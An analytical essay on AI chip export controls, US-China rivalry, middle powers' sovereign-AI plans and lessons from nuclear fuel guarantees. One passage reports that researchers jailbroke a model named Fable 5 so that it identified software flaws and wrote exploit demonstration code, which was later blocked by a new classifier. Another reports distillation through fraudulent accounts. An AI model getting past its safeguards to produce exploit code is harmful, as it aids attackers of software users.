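AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were sitting in Hong Kong by early November. Hong Kong cannot easily use them because, at 700 watts each, they would need 420 megawatts before cooling, and Tom's Hardware reports that the city lacks the power.

According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors on 17 November that the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of this generation to China and had left them out of its forecast. It had sold $2.4 billion of them there in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Kress did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent.

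### Why a state short of chips refused them

Chinese companies wanted the H200, and by the end of October sellers on the mainland's unofficial market were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $890,000) for a server with eight of them, roughly three times the price a year earlier. At that price, the chips in Hong Kong would be worth 450 billion yuan, close to the 500 billion yuan in additional support that Beijing was reportedly planning for its chip industry. However, the price would fall long before anyone could sell them all.

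Beijing's main reason for holding back seems to be that buying American chips takes orders away from Chinese manufacturers, which need them in order to improve. Suppose that imported chips would give a country 100 units of computing power a year and domestic chips 60, and that domestic chips gain 20 units after each year in which local firms buy them. The country makes the following totals over four years:

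| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imports throughout | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 400 |
| Imports, cut off after a year | 100 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 340 |
| Domestic chips throughout | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 | 360 |

Buying domestic chips gains 20 if a cut-off comes and loses 40 if it doesn't, so it is the better choice only if the chance of a cut-off is above two in three. That is a high probability, but Chinese officials had seen the United States allow, restrict and again allow sales of the H20 in little more than three months. Over six years, domestic chips would come out ahead by 660 to 600 even if imports never stopped. However, the example is biased toward domestic chips because it assumes that foreign chips never improve. Like Beijing's wider preference for domestic chips, the refusal is evidence against a race for the best model this year, but it is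 consistent with a plan to win a longer race.

Beijing's policy was a compromise. The Information reported in July that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, but should prioritize Chinese processors for running them. The policy makes sense for a government that worries about supply. If Nvidia's chips stopped coming, a company could still use the models it had already trained on them, but a hospital or bank whose AI ran on those chips would struggle to add more or replace them. The policy also keeps Chinese developers near the frontier, which suggests that officials care about capability too.

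Some evidence suggests that China is not simply pursuing independence from American suppliers. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a less powerful Nvidia graphics card that complies with American rules. At list price, the orders would cost over $35 billion. They are company orders, and Beijing may still block them as it blocked the H200. If it allows them, it will have accepted heavy dependence on an American supplier. Beijing may also have resisted the H200 partly to bargain for better chips or better terms.

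### Rented chips and the November rule

A Chinese company that rents servers in Malaysia can train its models on chips that never enter China. For a time, it could also buy the chips for its own data centres there. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* traces this opening to the US government's announcement in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Biden rule. Nobody outside the industry knows how many chips Chinese companies bought abroad in the following year.

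On 31 May 2026, BIS said that Chinese-owned companies had needed licences everywhere outside the United States since 2023. A spokesperson quoted by Quartz (2026) called this a clarification of existing requirements. The guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had, and it did not address companies that rented chips.

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which BIS released on 16 November 2026, covers rented access to advanced chips. A seller now needs a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre that provides significant computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres and chip sellers must investigate who owns their customers. BIS made an exception for commercial recommender systems, which choose what shoppers and social media users see, because it considers them a lesser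 threat. The stated aim is to make it harder for Chinese and other restricted companies to train advanced models.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the seller reports the shipment. BIS threatens to restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion and to tighten controls on their own access to chips. BIS also made it harder for factories to show that chips they make for designers in restricted countries are harmless. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that companies with sales under way have 90 days to get the new licences.

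Because it exempts recommender systems, this rule is good evidence that the US government is concerned with capability. A government short of chips would want to keep them from a Chinese online shop as much as from a Chinese AI laboratory. The US government is willing to let Chinese companies use American chips abroad in large numbers, as long as they don't train advanced models on them.

Domestic politics may explain the timing, though. BIS faced reports that it had ignored smuggling, and The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) describes the Commerce Department as scrambling to show that it was strict. Jensen Huang had just resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in a scandal involving a business associate from Megaspeed, a company that had reportedly bought $12 billion of AI chips. In its announcement, BIS (2026) said, unusually, that the Treasury and the National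 Security Council had written the rule and directed it to act.

China's government objected on 17 November. A foreign ministry spokesman, quoted in Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), promised "necessary measures" to protect Chinese interests. The commerce ministry was more explicit, threatening countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

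The rule came into force two days later (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Yet on 24 November China's commerce ministry extended the suspension of its mineral ban, moving the suspension's end date from 27 November 2026 to 27 January 2027 (Xinhua, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*, 2026).

China therefore did not retaliate with gallium, at least not immediately. But this suspension lasts two months, compared with a year for the previous one. American buyers can get their minerals for now, and the Chinese government can threaten their supply again in January.

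### Three summits and a short truce

Trump and Xi have met three times in 2026: in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the American rule took effect. The results of the earlier meetings include a Board of Trade, a framework for reducing tariffs on $30 billion of goods, and an extension of the truce to 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

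CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that Trump and Xi's September summit produced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and faster work on military crisis communications. The White House added that the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Trump said they discussed AI again in Shenzhen.

Such a channel could be valuable if an AI system caused damage and each government suspected the other of an attack. It might help prevent the "flash war" that Brundage fears. But it would not limit what either country may build, and it would not assure either of supply. The two governments have so far kept safety talks separate from their dispute over chips and minerals, which may be why the talks have continued after each new restriction.

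Supply has remained unreliable under the truce. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that rare-earth shipments are still far below their level before the trade war escalated in 2025. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, says in the article that China has learned to keep its promises "step by step", and analysts add that holding back concessions gives Beijing leverage. This is sensible bargaining, but it also gives American manufacturers good reason to look for other suppliers. Analysts expect Trump and Xi to extend the truce at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

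Both governments are also telling their people to buy less from the other. In October the United States ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026), and it is considering making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models. Like Beijing with its limits on the H200, Washington is refusing something its rival is willing to supply.

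### Did the controls slow China?

Huawei is China's main hope of replacing Nvidia. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg later reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading Ascend chip in 2026. If Kessler was right, the H200s waiting in Hong Kong equal at least three years of Huawei's output at the 2025 rate. Reuters reported this November that Chinese chips still could not match the H200.

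Huawei's early output also depended partly on foreign factories. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart one of its Ascend processors and found a part made by TSMC, which had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020 because of earlier American controls. Huawei now relies on Chinese factories, which cannot buy ASML's best machines, and on the high-bandwidth memory it has stored or can get in China.

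Smuggling has filled some of the gap. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Some of Megaspeed's purchases may also have reached China. Sellers in China were asking more than 20 million yuan for a server with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, a high price that suggests smuggling has not come close to meeting demand.

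Chinese developers can also learn from American models without the chips that trained them. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, which takes far less computing power than developing the same abilities from scratch. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Distillation helps a follower more than a leader, because it requires a better model to copy. The developer also still needs chips to run the finished model for millions of users.

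The controls have both slowed China and hastened its self-sufficiency. Chinese buyers have paid three times last year's price for chips, which is strong evidence that the controls made chips scarce and limited China's computing power. The effect on China's best models, which made up a quarter of the leading models in Caixin's index this March, is less clear. With unlimited chips, those models might have been better, as Liang's complaint suggests, or their developers might have had less reason to use chips efficiently.

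China was already pursuing self-sufficiency in chips when the US controls began, having set up its first national chip fund eight years earlier, in 2014. But the controls brought Chinese chipmakers customers. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told investors that his company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to zero. Beijing's own restrictions contributed to that fall, but Beijing would have found them much harder to impose if Chinese companies had never lost an American supplier.

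The American measures also worked against one another. Refusing to sell Nvidia's chips sent Chinese buyers to Huawei, while refusing to sell chipmaking machines and memory limited what Huawei could make for them. The US government tried to win those buyers back with the H20 and H200 but kept the limits on machines and memory. If Beijing had accepted, China would have had more computing power but a weaker chip industry, and it would have depended on licences that the United States could withdraw. Offering to sell the machines would have done more for China's supply assurance, but a government that wants to stay ahead has the least reason to sell those.

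## What do states without frontier AI want?

The United States and China can each retaliate when the other restricts its supplies, but most countries have little to withhold. According to *Sovereign AI*, three American companies receive about 85 percent of Canada's spending on cloud infrastructure, and another three account for roughly 88 percent of the models that businesses there use. Canada is a middle power, a state with wealth and influence but without a frontier AI industry like that of the United States or China. Middle powers have to decide whether to try to catch up with the leaders or settle for dependable access to what the leaders make. The American government showed them in June 2026 how quickly their access could end.

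### One contest or two

In *The Great AI Game*, an analysis for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, Späth (2026) argues that states are competing in two separate contests. For the United States and China, coming second is a loss that grows over time. Other states compete over the terms of their dependence, and can get AI that is good enough for most purposes without building a frontier model. If he is right, the two leaders want capability superiority and the rest want supply assurance.

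Some of Späth's best evidence comes from the war in Ukraine, a country with no frontier AI company. Ukrainian drones carry cameras and processors that let them follow a target after jamming has cut the link to the pilot, and more than 200 Ukrainian companies help make AI-powered drones. Another of his examples suggests that a modest supply of AI isn't always enough. American planners selected over 1,000 Iranian targets in 24 hours using a targeting system that runs partly on Anthropic's Claude. At its peak, the system processed about 20 billion tokens (fragments of words) a day. An army that wanted to copy this would need a strong model and a lot of computing power. Späth accepts that access to computing power will matter more as AI systems become more capable.

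*The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), an essay from the Bennett School at the University of Cambridge, calls the arms-race metaphor harmful to middle powers because it makes AI policy look like a choice between Washington and Beijing. It recommends that these countries look for the weak points in their own supply and use public contracts to support domestic firms. Vietnam does some of this, backing a national technology company and local-language models while welcoming foreign talent, data and computing power. Britain is a bad example because its government chose AI as an industry to promote but signalled that it would go easier on the dominant technology companies, which makes it harder for British ones to grow.

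Chatham House, a London think tank, agrees that only the United States and China seek to dominate the frontier. But its survey of national strategies found many ambitious goals in other countries. Israel wants to be an AI superpower, Saudi Arabia a global leader by 2030, and France an AI "powerhouse". Vietnam hopes to rank among the top four countries in Southeast Asia in AI. South Korea announced a $75 billion investment in June 2025, and its lead strategist wants control of AI from end to end.

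South Korea's aim is large-scale supply assurance, because it wants no critical part to depend on a foreign company or government. The other aims do sound like a wish for rank, but they may not mean much, because a government that wants foreign investors has good reason to call its country a future leader. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, names soft power as Singapore's main motive, although the strategy it quotes is mostly about connecting to global networks and pooling resources.

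Regional rivalry is a reason to doubt that the middle powers want only supply, because states also seek superiority over their own rivals. Israel's main rival is Iran, so Israel could give up on matching OpenAI and still insist on better targeting software than its neighbours have. Späth's division between states seeking superiority and states seeking supply works well for the frontier, but a state in the second group may still be competing hard for superiority over a neighbour.

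### The Fable cut-off

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. The public version, Fable 5, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic offered it only to vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, a scheme to find and repair software flaws before attackers can use them.

Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the department's letter did not explain the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

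The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. The researchers used it to get Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could write the same demonstration, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but other researchers could check its claim. David Sacks, a White House adviser quoted by InfoQ (2026), said the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the fault and Fable would then return to general release.

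Safety concerns explain why the government wanted a repair, but not why it singled out foreigners, since an American criminal could misuse Fable as easily as a foreign one. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) therefore treats the order as an extension of the chip controls, meant partly to stop Chinese developers from distilling the new models. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) also links the order to anxiety about China.

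The export order may have targeted foreigners only because export law, which applies to them, was the quickest power available. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) notes that Trump's executive order earlier that month had explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing. The administration was also in a legal fight with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply chain risk. The export order is therefore weaker evidence of a wish for superiority than the limits on chipmaking machines.

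### Who got access back

The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

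Foreign buyers regained access to the model but got no guarantee that they would keep it. The Commerce Department can withdraw access again when it sees fit, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. Lutnick also said that his officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026), which offers little reassurance to governments whose interests might differ.

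America's allies waited much longer for Mythos. Anthropic had agreed by 1 June to give it to ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release*, 2026), but the European Commission did not confirm until 10 September that ENISA had Mythos 5 (Newman, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*, 2026). By then Anthropic had released a newer version, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September, and only to selected American organisations.

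Britain's AI Security Institute did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute until after launch, and that British officials feared a protectionist turn among American companies. Anthropic gave no public explanation. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release days earlier, so this may have been one company's decision about one model. But it shows that a foreign government can lose access without any order from Washington.

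### What other governments said and did

The cut-off was close to a natural experiment because every foreign government lost the same models on the same evening, whatever its own policy had been. There was no unaffected country to compare them with, so the best test is whether governments did anything new afterwards.

Thomas Regnier, a spokesman for the European Commission, said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi (2026), *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*) and that Europe needed more technological sovereignty. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was milder, telling reporters that nobody had done anything wrong but that it would be wrong not to "build out and diversify" (Bloomberg, *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026)). Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime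 minister, asked for an exemption from the ban, but a source told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* adds that American officials preferred to lift the ban for everyone at once.

Most of these complaints were about access rather than America's lead, but some politicians wanted to compete. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, as saying that the most capable models now determine "who wins and who loses in warfare". French politicians called for more support for Mistral, the EU's most credible developer of frontier models. The French AI and Digital Council also wanted European frontier research, but mainly so that no one else could switch off Europe's AI.

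Money and law moved much less than the speeches did:

| Response | Timing | What it involved |
|---|---|---|
| EU Technological Sovereignty Package | 3 June, before the cut-off | Proposed laws on chips, cloud computing and AI, and a target of €422 billion in investment |
| Canada's "AI for All" strategy | 4 June, before the cut-off | A plan to build a "sovereign AI foundation" |
| Mythos for ENISA | Agreed before the cut-off, delivered in September | Use for cyber defence only |
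| EU talks with Washington | June and July, after the cut-off | A planned dialogue on frontier models, chips and cybersecurity |
| EU action plan on cybersecurity and AI | July, after the cut-off | Better testing, and arrangements for secure access to advanced models |

The EU and Canada published their plans in the ten days before the cut-off, so it did not prompt them. The Commission hopes to reach €422 billion over a decade, but Nolan reports that it had not settled how to finance this. In June, France's domestic intelligence agency announced that it was replacing the American data-analysis company Palantir with a French supplier, and Germany's made a similar change. Agencies take much longer than a few weeks to prepare such purchases, so these were probably under way before the cut-off. The main new responses were talks and a plan, and the clearest result by the autumn was that ENISA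 had Mythos 5.

European governments also kept working with the United States. In late June, around the time the ban ended, the EU and several of its members joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian AI company Cohere told Axios that governments had decided to work with the Americans where they could and "build around what we can't".

This modest response was reasonable, because a buyer cut off from a model loses only the difference in value between that model and the next best alternative. Suppose that Fable is worth 100 a day to a country's hospitals and that an older model, still available, is worth 95. Without Fable, the hospitals would lose 5 a day, or 95 over nineteen days, which is less than the value of a single day's use. That loss would not justify building a frontier laboratory. An order covering every American model would do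 far more harm, and governments now have more reason to think one is possible. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor, told Nolan that Europeans had always known about their dependence "but never really felt" it.

Cyber defence is different because an older model may be useless against an attacker who has a newer one. The model a defender needs then depends on what its enemies have, so seeking an assured supply comes close to competing over relative capability. This may be why the EU pursued Mythos for months while most of its industrial plans moved at their usual speed. Supply was still not guaranteed after Fable returned, so the EU's decision to continue those plans does not prove that it wanted to outrank other states.

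### What sovereign AI programmes buy

Governments use the term "sovereign AI" for almost any effort to own or control some of the layers AI depends on, such as chips, data centres and models. The European Union, India and the United Arab Emirates have funded different layers, with different results.

The EU is trying to strengthen nearly all of them. Its InvestAI programme aims to raise up to €200 billion, according to *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The plans include "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips for training frontier models, at an estimated cost of €20 billion in public and private money. Späth reports repeated delays, with bidding due to open only in July 2026. Europe uses about 20 percent of the world's microchips but makes 9 percent, mostly older kinds.

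The EU also wants to triple its data-centre capacity within five to seven years. It has about 5 percent of the world's AI computing power, and Späth expects global data-centre capacity to double between 2026 and 2030. If AI computing power grew at these rates over the same period, the EU's share would rise only to about 7.5 percent. European hospitals and companies would have three times as much computing power to use, so the plan is sensible for supply assurance. It is a poor plan for taking the lead, because the EU would remain far behind the United States, which has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power.

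The EU's plans may not protect it much against a cut-off, however. Under the proposed cloud law, only about 10 percent of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong sovereignty standard, and suppliers from anywhere could compete for the rest. Cristina Caffarra, an economist who campaigns for European technology, called the package "very feeble" and said the Commission had weakened it under American pressure.

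In 2024, India's government approved about 104 billion rupees ($1.25 billion) for its IndiaAI Mission, which pays for public computing power, training data and models suited to India. CSET lists Sarvam AI's models for Indian languages and the government-backed BharatGen among the results. India also has publicly governed systems for digital identity and payments, which give the state a say in how AI reaches its citizens. India has gained some control over data and language models, but very little over hardware. Its developers still rely on chips from Nvidia and AMD and on American cloud companies.

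The Emirates have concentrated on hardware and have committed to invest $200 billion in AI infrastructure. A campus planned in Abu Dhabi is eventually to have 5 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, nearly three times what Saudi Arabia hopes to have by 2030. OpenAI is to use part of the campus. Owning the hardware has not brought the Emirates much control. Under a 2024 deal, the Emirati company G42 owns the physical infrastructure, while Microsoft operates it and handles compliance under an agreement that involves the American and Emirati governments. Tanner and colleagues conclude that the Emirates gave up control of many decisions on governance and security in return for scale.

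The Fable order covered Emiratis along with everyone else. Data centres at home made no difference, because Emiratis lacked the model itself. The French council warns its own government that hosting computing power on French soil might help in negotiations with Washington but could not prevent a cut-off of American services. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, responded to the order by asking that trusted partners help design such controls. The UAE has tied its data centres to American companies, so a say in the rules may be worth more to it than another gigawatt of computing capacity.

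### Why no one can own every layer

A state needs all the layers at once, so a supplier that controls one of them can stop the whole system. Tanner and colleagues call independence at every layer "structurally infeasible for almost any country". They report that the EU imports over 80 percent of its technology, even though they rate it as a leader in every layer except computing hardware. A bloc can lead in a layer because it is good at part of it and still depend on imports for the rest.

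Governments can fill some gaps with money. Japan has put more than $16 billion of public funds into Rapidus, a startup that plans to make chips with some of the world's smallest circuits. If it succeeds, Japan will depend less on Taiwan but will still need lithography machines from ASML. Skilled people may be even harder to get. Späth cites an estimate that fewer than 1,000 researchers can build and improve frontier models, and says that training such a researcher takes about a decade. American companies have offered the best of them hundreds of millions of dollars in pay, which few governments could match.

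Brookings and the Centre for European Policy Studies published Tanner and colleagues' report, and both take donations from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Those companies would lose business if governments became independent of them, so the report's finding that independence is impossible needs checking. The finding is sound, since Späth reaches the same conclusion and the monopolies do exist.

Both analyses recommend that states manage their dependence instead, by mapping it, using several suppliers and making it easy to switch between them. Späth thinks that states have real bargaining power where a few companies compete, as in cloud computing, and none where there is only one supplier. This holds for prices but less so for cut-offs, because the largest cloud companies are all under US jurisdiction. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, suggests pooling computing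 power with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. That would spread the cost of a large data centre, but the partners would still have to buy the chips from outside the group.

### Open-weight models as another supply

Open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once a state has a copy, are the cheapest protection against a cut-off of this kind. They are also close to the frontier. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), calculated that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Späth gives a range of three to six months, while some of the analysts Tanner and colleagues cite put the average lag at 15 months. Raschka's figure is the newest and the most useful for a buyer today, but it leaves out restricted models such as Mythos. In October, the research group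 Epoch AI found a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity.

For most public services, a three-month delay hardly matters. Companies with closed models pull ahead and open developers then catch up, a pattern Späth calls a rubber band. The open developers rely partly on distillation, so the supply of open models depends on closed ones. If American companies learned to prevent distillation, or stopped selling their best models to the public, the gap would probably widen. Späth warns that states that had planned around open models could then be stranded.

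The other weakness is that most of the best open models are Chinese, including nine of the top ten by CSET's count. Beijing could tell its companies to stop publishing new ones. A model that is three months behind the frontier today would be 15 months behind after a year without a replacement. The effect would be much more gradual than that of the Fable order, so a government would have time to find another source. Raschka puts Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, about six months behind the frontier, so a state that refuses to use Chinese models is currently about three months further behind than one that accepts them. A state could also keep copies of both Chinese and American models.

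Running a Chinese AI model on domestic servers removes some of the worries about using it. German regulators' concerns about the DeepSeek app are about data protection, and a hospital that runs its own copy of the model need not send any data to China. The hospital would still have to check the model for hidden flaws and political bias, and it would need chips to run it. According to CSET, the Chinese company Zhipu AI offers governments its models together with the necessary hardware. The customer can keep the whole system in its own building, but depends on Chinese technology for repairs and expansion.

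Governments may also disagree about whether the most capable models should be open. The French council accuses large American companies of exaggerating the dangers of AI so that only a few firms can have it, though it acknowledges that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who no longer works for any of them, also distrusts open-weight models. The council is right that restrictions on publishing would hurt middle powers. But a government can't recall an open model from a criminal gang any more than from a foreign hospital, and this will be harder to ignore as open models get better at cyberattacks.

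For now, American restrictions make Chinese AI more attractive. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* mentions reports that the best Chinese models can do most of what Fable 5 does. Export controls on American models cannot restrict the supply of Chinese ones. A middle power that wants only enough AI for its needs can therefore turn to China when the United States becomes unreliable, and the United States then loses some of the influence it hoped to gain by leading in AI.

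## What do nuclear fuel guarantees show?

Governments have offered each other guaranteed supplies of nuclear fuel since the 1950s, so the nuclear industry has the longest record of any industry on how states respond to such promises. Most power reactors run on enriched uranium, and a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also make material for bombs. Suppliers have therefore offered fuel to countries that agree not to build such plants. The offer should appeal to a country that wants only electricity and trusts the supplier, but not to one that wants the option of a bomb, because guaranteed fuel wouldn't give it that option. Some proposals for AI chips copy these arrangements.

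### Why reactor fuel is a weapons problem

Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that most reactors and uranium bombs depend on. Enrichment raises that share by removing other uranium atoms. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent, and a bomb typically needs about 90 percent. *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), says the same equipment can enrich uranium to either level.

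Enriching uranium from 4 percent uranium-235 to 90 percent takes less work than enriching natural uranium to 4 percent. Of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235. To reach 4 percent, a plant has to remove 825 of the others, leaving 175 atoms. To reach 90 percent, it has to remove only another 167. If the plant leaves 0.3 percent uranium-235 in its waste, the standard formula implies that a country with 4 percent uranium has already done about two-thirds of the enrichment work needed for a bomb. A country with 60 percent uranium has done about 98 percent of it.

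President Dwight Eisenhower proposed sharing nuclear technology in his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. Under his plan, the leading powers would contribute nuclear material to an international agency, which would hold it much like a modern fuel bank. Richard Cleary notes in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* (2012) that Eisenhower never mentioned the danger of fuel-making plants. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them but kept an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. An expert group convened by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA 2005) found no legal barrier to enrichment by a treaty member that keeps this promise. Suppliers therefore have to persuade countries to give up enrichment.

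### How the United States lost its reputation

In the early 1970s the United States was the only country that sold uranium enrichment abroad on a large scale. The Atomic Energy Commission enriched the uranium at three plants the government had built for defence. In May 1973 it told customers to sign contracts eight years before their first delivery. Those who would need fuel between mid-1978 and mid-1982 had until 30 June 1974 to sign.

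GAO, which audits the government for Congress, described the rush that followed. At the end of May 1974, the commission's Brussels office expected Western European countries to request fuel for only seven reactors. A month later it had 33 requests. The oil crisis had led several governments to expand their nuclear programmes, and the European enrichment projects faced doubts and delays. A deadline for a scarce product also gives every buyer a reason to order before the others do.

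Signed and requested contracts now covered reactors with a combined capacity of 364,000 megawatts, while the plants could supply at most 320,000. In August the commission offered firm contracts to all 15 waiting American reactors and to 33 foreign ones. It offered the remaining 45 foreign customers contracts that would take effect only if regulators approved recycled plutonium as fuel. Then it stopped taking new orders. President Richard Nixon promised on 6 August that the United States would supply the 45 in any case, and resigned three days later.

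The commission had also made exceptions. While other customers waited, it signed provisional contracts with Egypt, Israel and Iran because Nixon had promised them fuel. It usually served customers in order of arrival, but that would have given Japan 25 firm contracts and Western Europe one, so it moved five of Japan's to France, West Germany and Spain. The change was arguably fairer, but it showed buyers that their place in the queue depended on politics.

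Much of the shortage came from excess orders. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission transcript *Proposed Briefing By DOE & Euratom Representatives on Export Matters* (1979) records William Voigt, the official in charge of enrichment, agreeing that customers could never have used the fuel as fast as they had ordered it. He explained that in 1975 the government had let them postpone or cancel orders without penalty. It had not built another plant because it wanted private companies to take over the business, but none had committed to doing so.

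Robert Ingersoll, the deputy secretary of state, warned Henry Kissinger in *Department of State Position on NSSM 209 (Uranium Enrichment Capacity)* that restoring American credibility was "as much a political and psychological matter" as a technical one. He also wanted other countries' dependence on American fuel to give Washington leverage against the spread of nuclear weapons. These aims conflict, because a supplier has leverage only if its customers believe it might stop deliveries.

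### The 1978 act and the customers who left

The United States reopened its order books for uranium enrichment in 1978, but Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act that year. India had tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Under the act, countries without recognised nuclear weapons had to accept inspection of all their nuclear activities to receive American nuclear exports, even if they already had an agreement with Washington on easier terms. India refused, and although the United States had agreed in 1963 to fuel India's Tarapur reactors for thirty years, France took over the supply in 1982.

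West Germany accepted inspections, but its utilities still worried about delays. In February 1979 one of them cancelled its American fuel contract for the Philippsburg-2 reactor. The Department of Energy (1979) told regulators that the utility was satisfied with the department's service but feared that export licences would not arrive on schedule. Some shipments had waited three to four months after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act passed in 1978.

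By July, customers had cancelled contracts for six German reactors and one Spanish one, worth about $1 billion. The Germans turned to Urenco, a British, Dutch and West German enrichment company, and the Spanish to Eurodif, its French-led competitor. Voigt estimated that American enrichment, at $88.65 per unit of work, was $20 to $30 cheaper than European enrichment. A 1,000-megawatt reactor needed about 100,000 units a year, so a European contract cost its owner an extra $2 million to $3 million annually. If a 100-day wait for fuel would have cost $50 million, paying the extra would have made sense if the chance of such a wait in any year was above 4 to 6 percent.

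The cancellations had other causes besides distrust. The Department of Energy linked four lost contracts in Germany and Spain to reactor projects that their owners had cancelled or delayed. Voigt also accepted that Bonn had pressed German utilities to buy from Urenco.

American policy did not create the European suppliers either. Urenco dates from 1971. France, which Public Citizen says had been excluded from Urenco, founded Eurodif in 1973, and Eurodif's partners came to include Spain, Italy, Belgium and Iran. The American decisions sent both companies customers. *Federal Uranium Enrichment Program*, a 1986 law article, similarly concludes that foreign competition may have been inevitable, but it also blames American policies for hastening it.

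### Brazil and the West German deal

In June 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil up to eight reactors, along with technology for enriching uranium and for reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used fuel. Brazilian officials said they could not rely on American fuel, and the conditional contracts gave them good reason to say so.

The American embassy suspected that this was partly an excuse. In *Telegram 5292 From the Embassy in Brazil to the Department of State*, the ambassador pointed out that Brazil had approached the Germans well before the contract problem arose. He thought that officials who already wanted the German deal might have exaggerated American unreliability. Brazil also wanted a high-technology industry, great-power status and the option of building nuclear explosives to offset Argentina's head start. Its own enrichment plant would serve all three aims, none of which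 an American fuel guarantee would advance.

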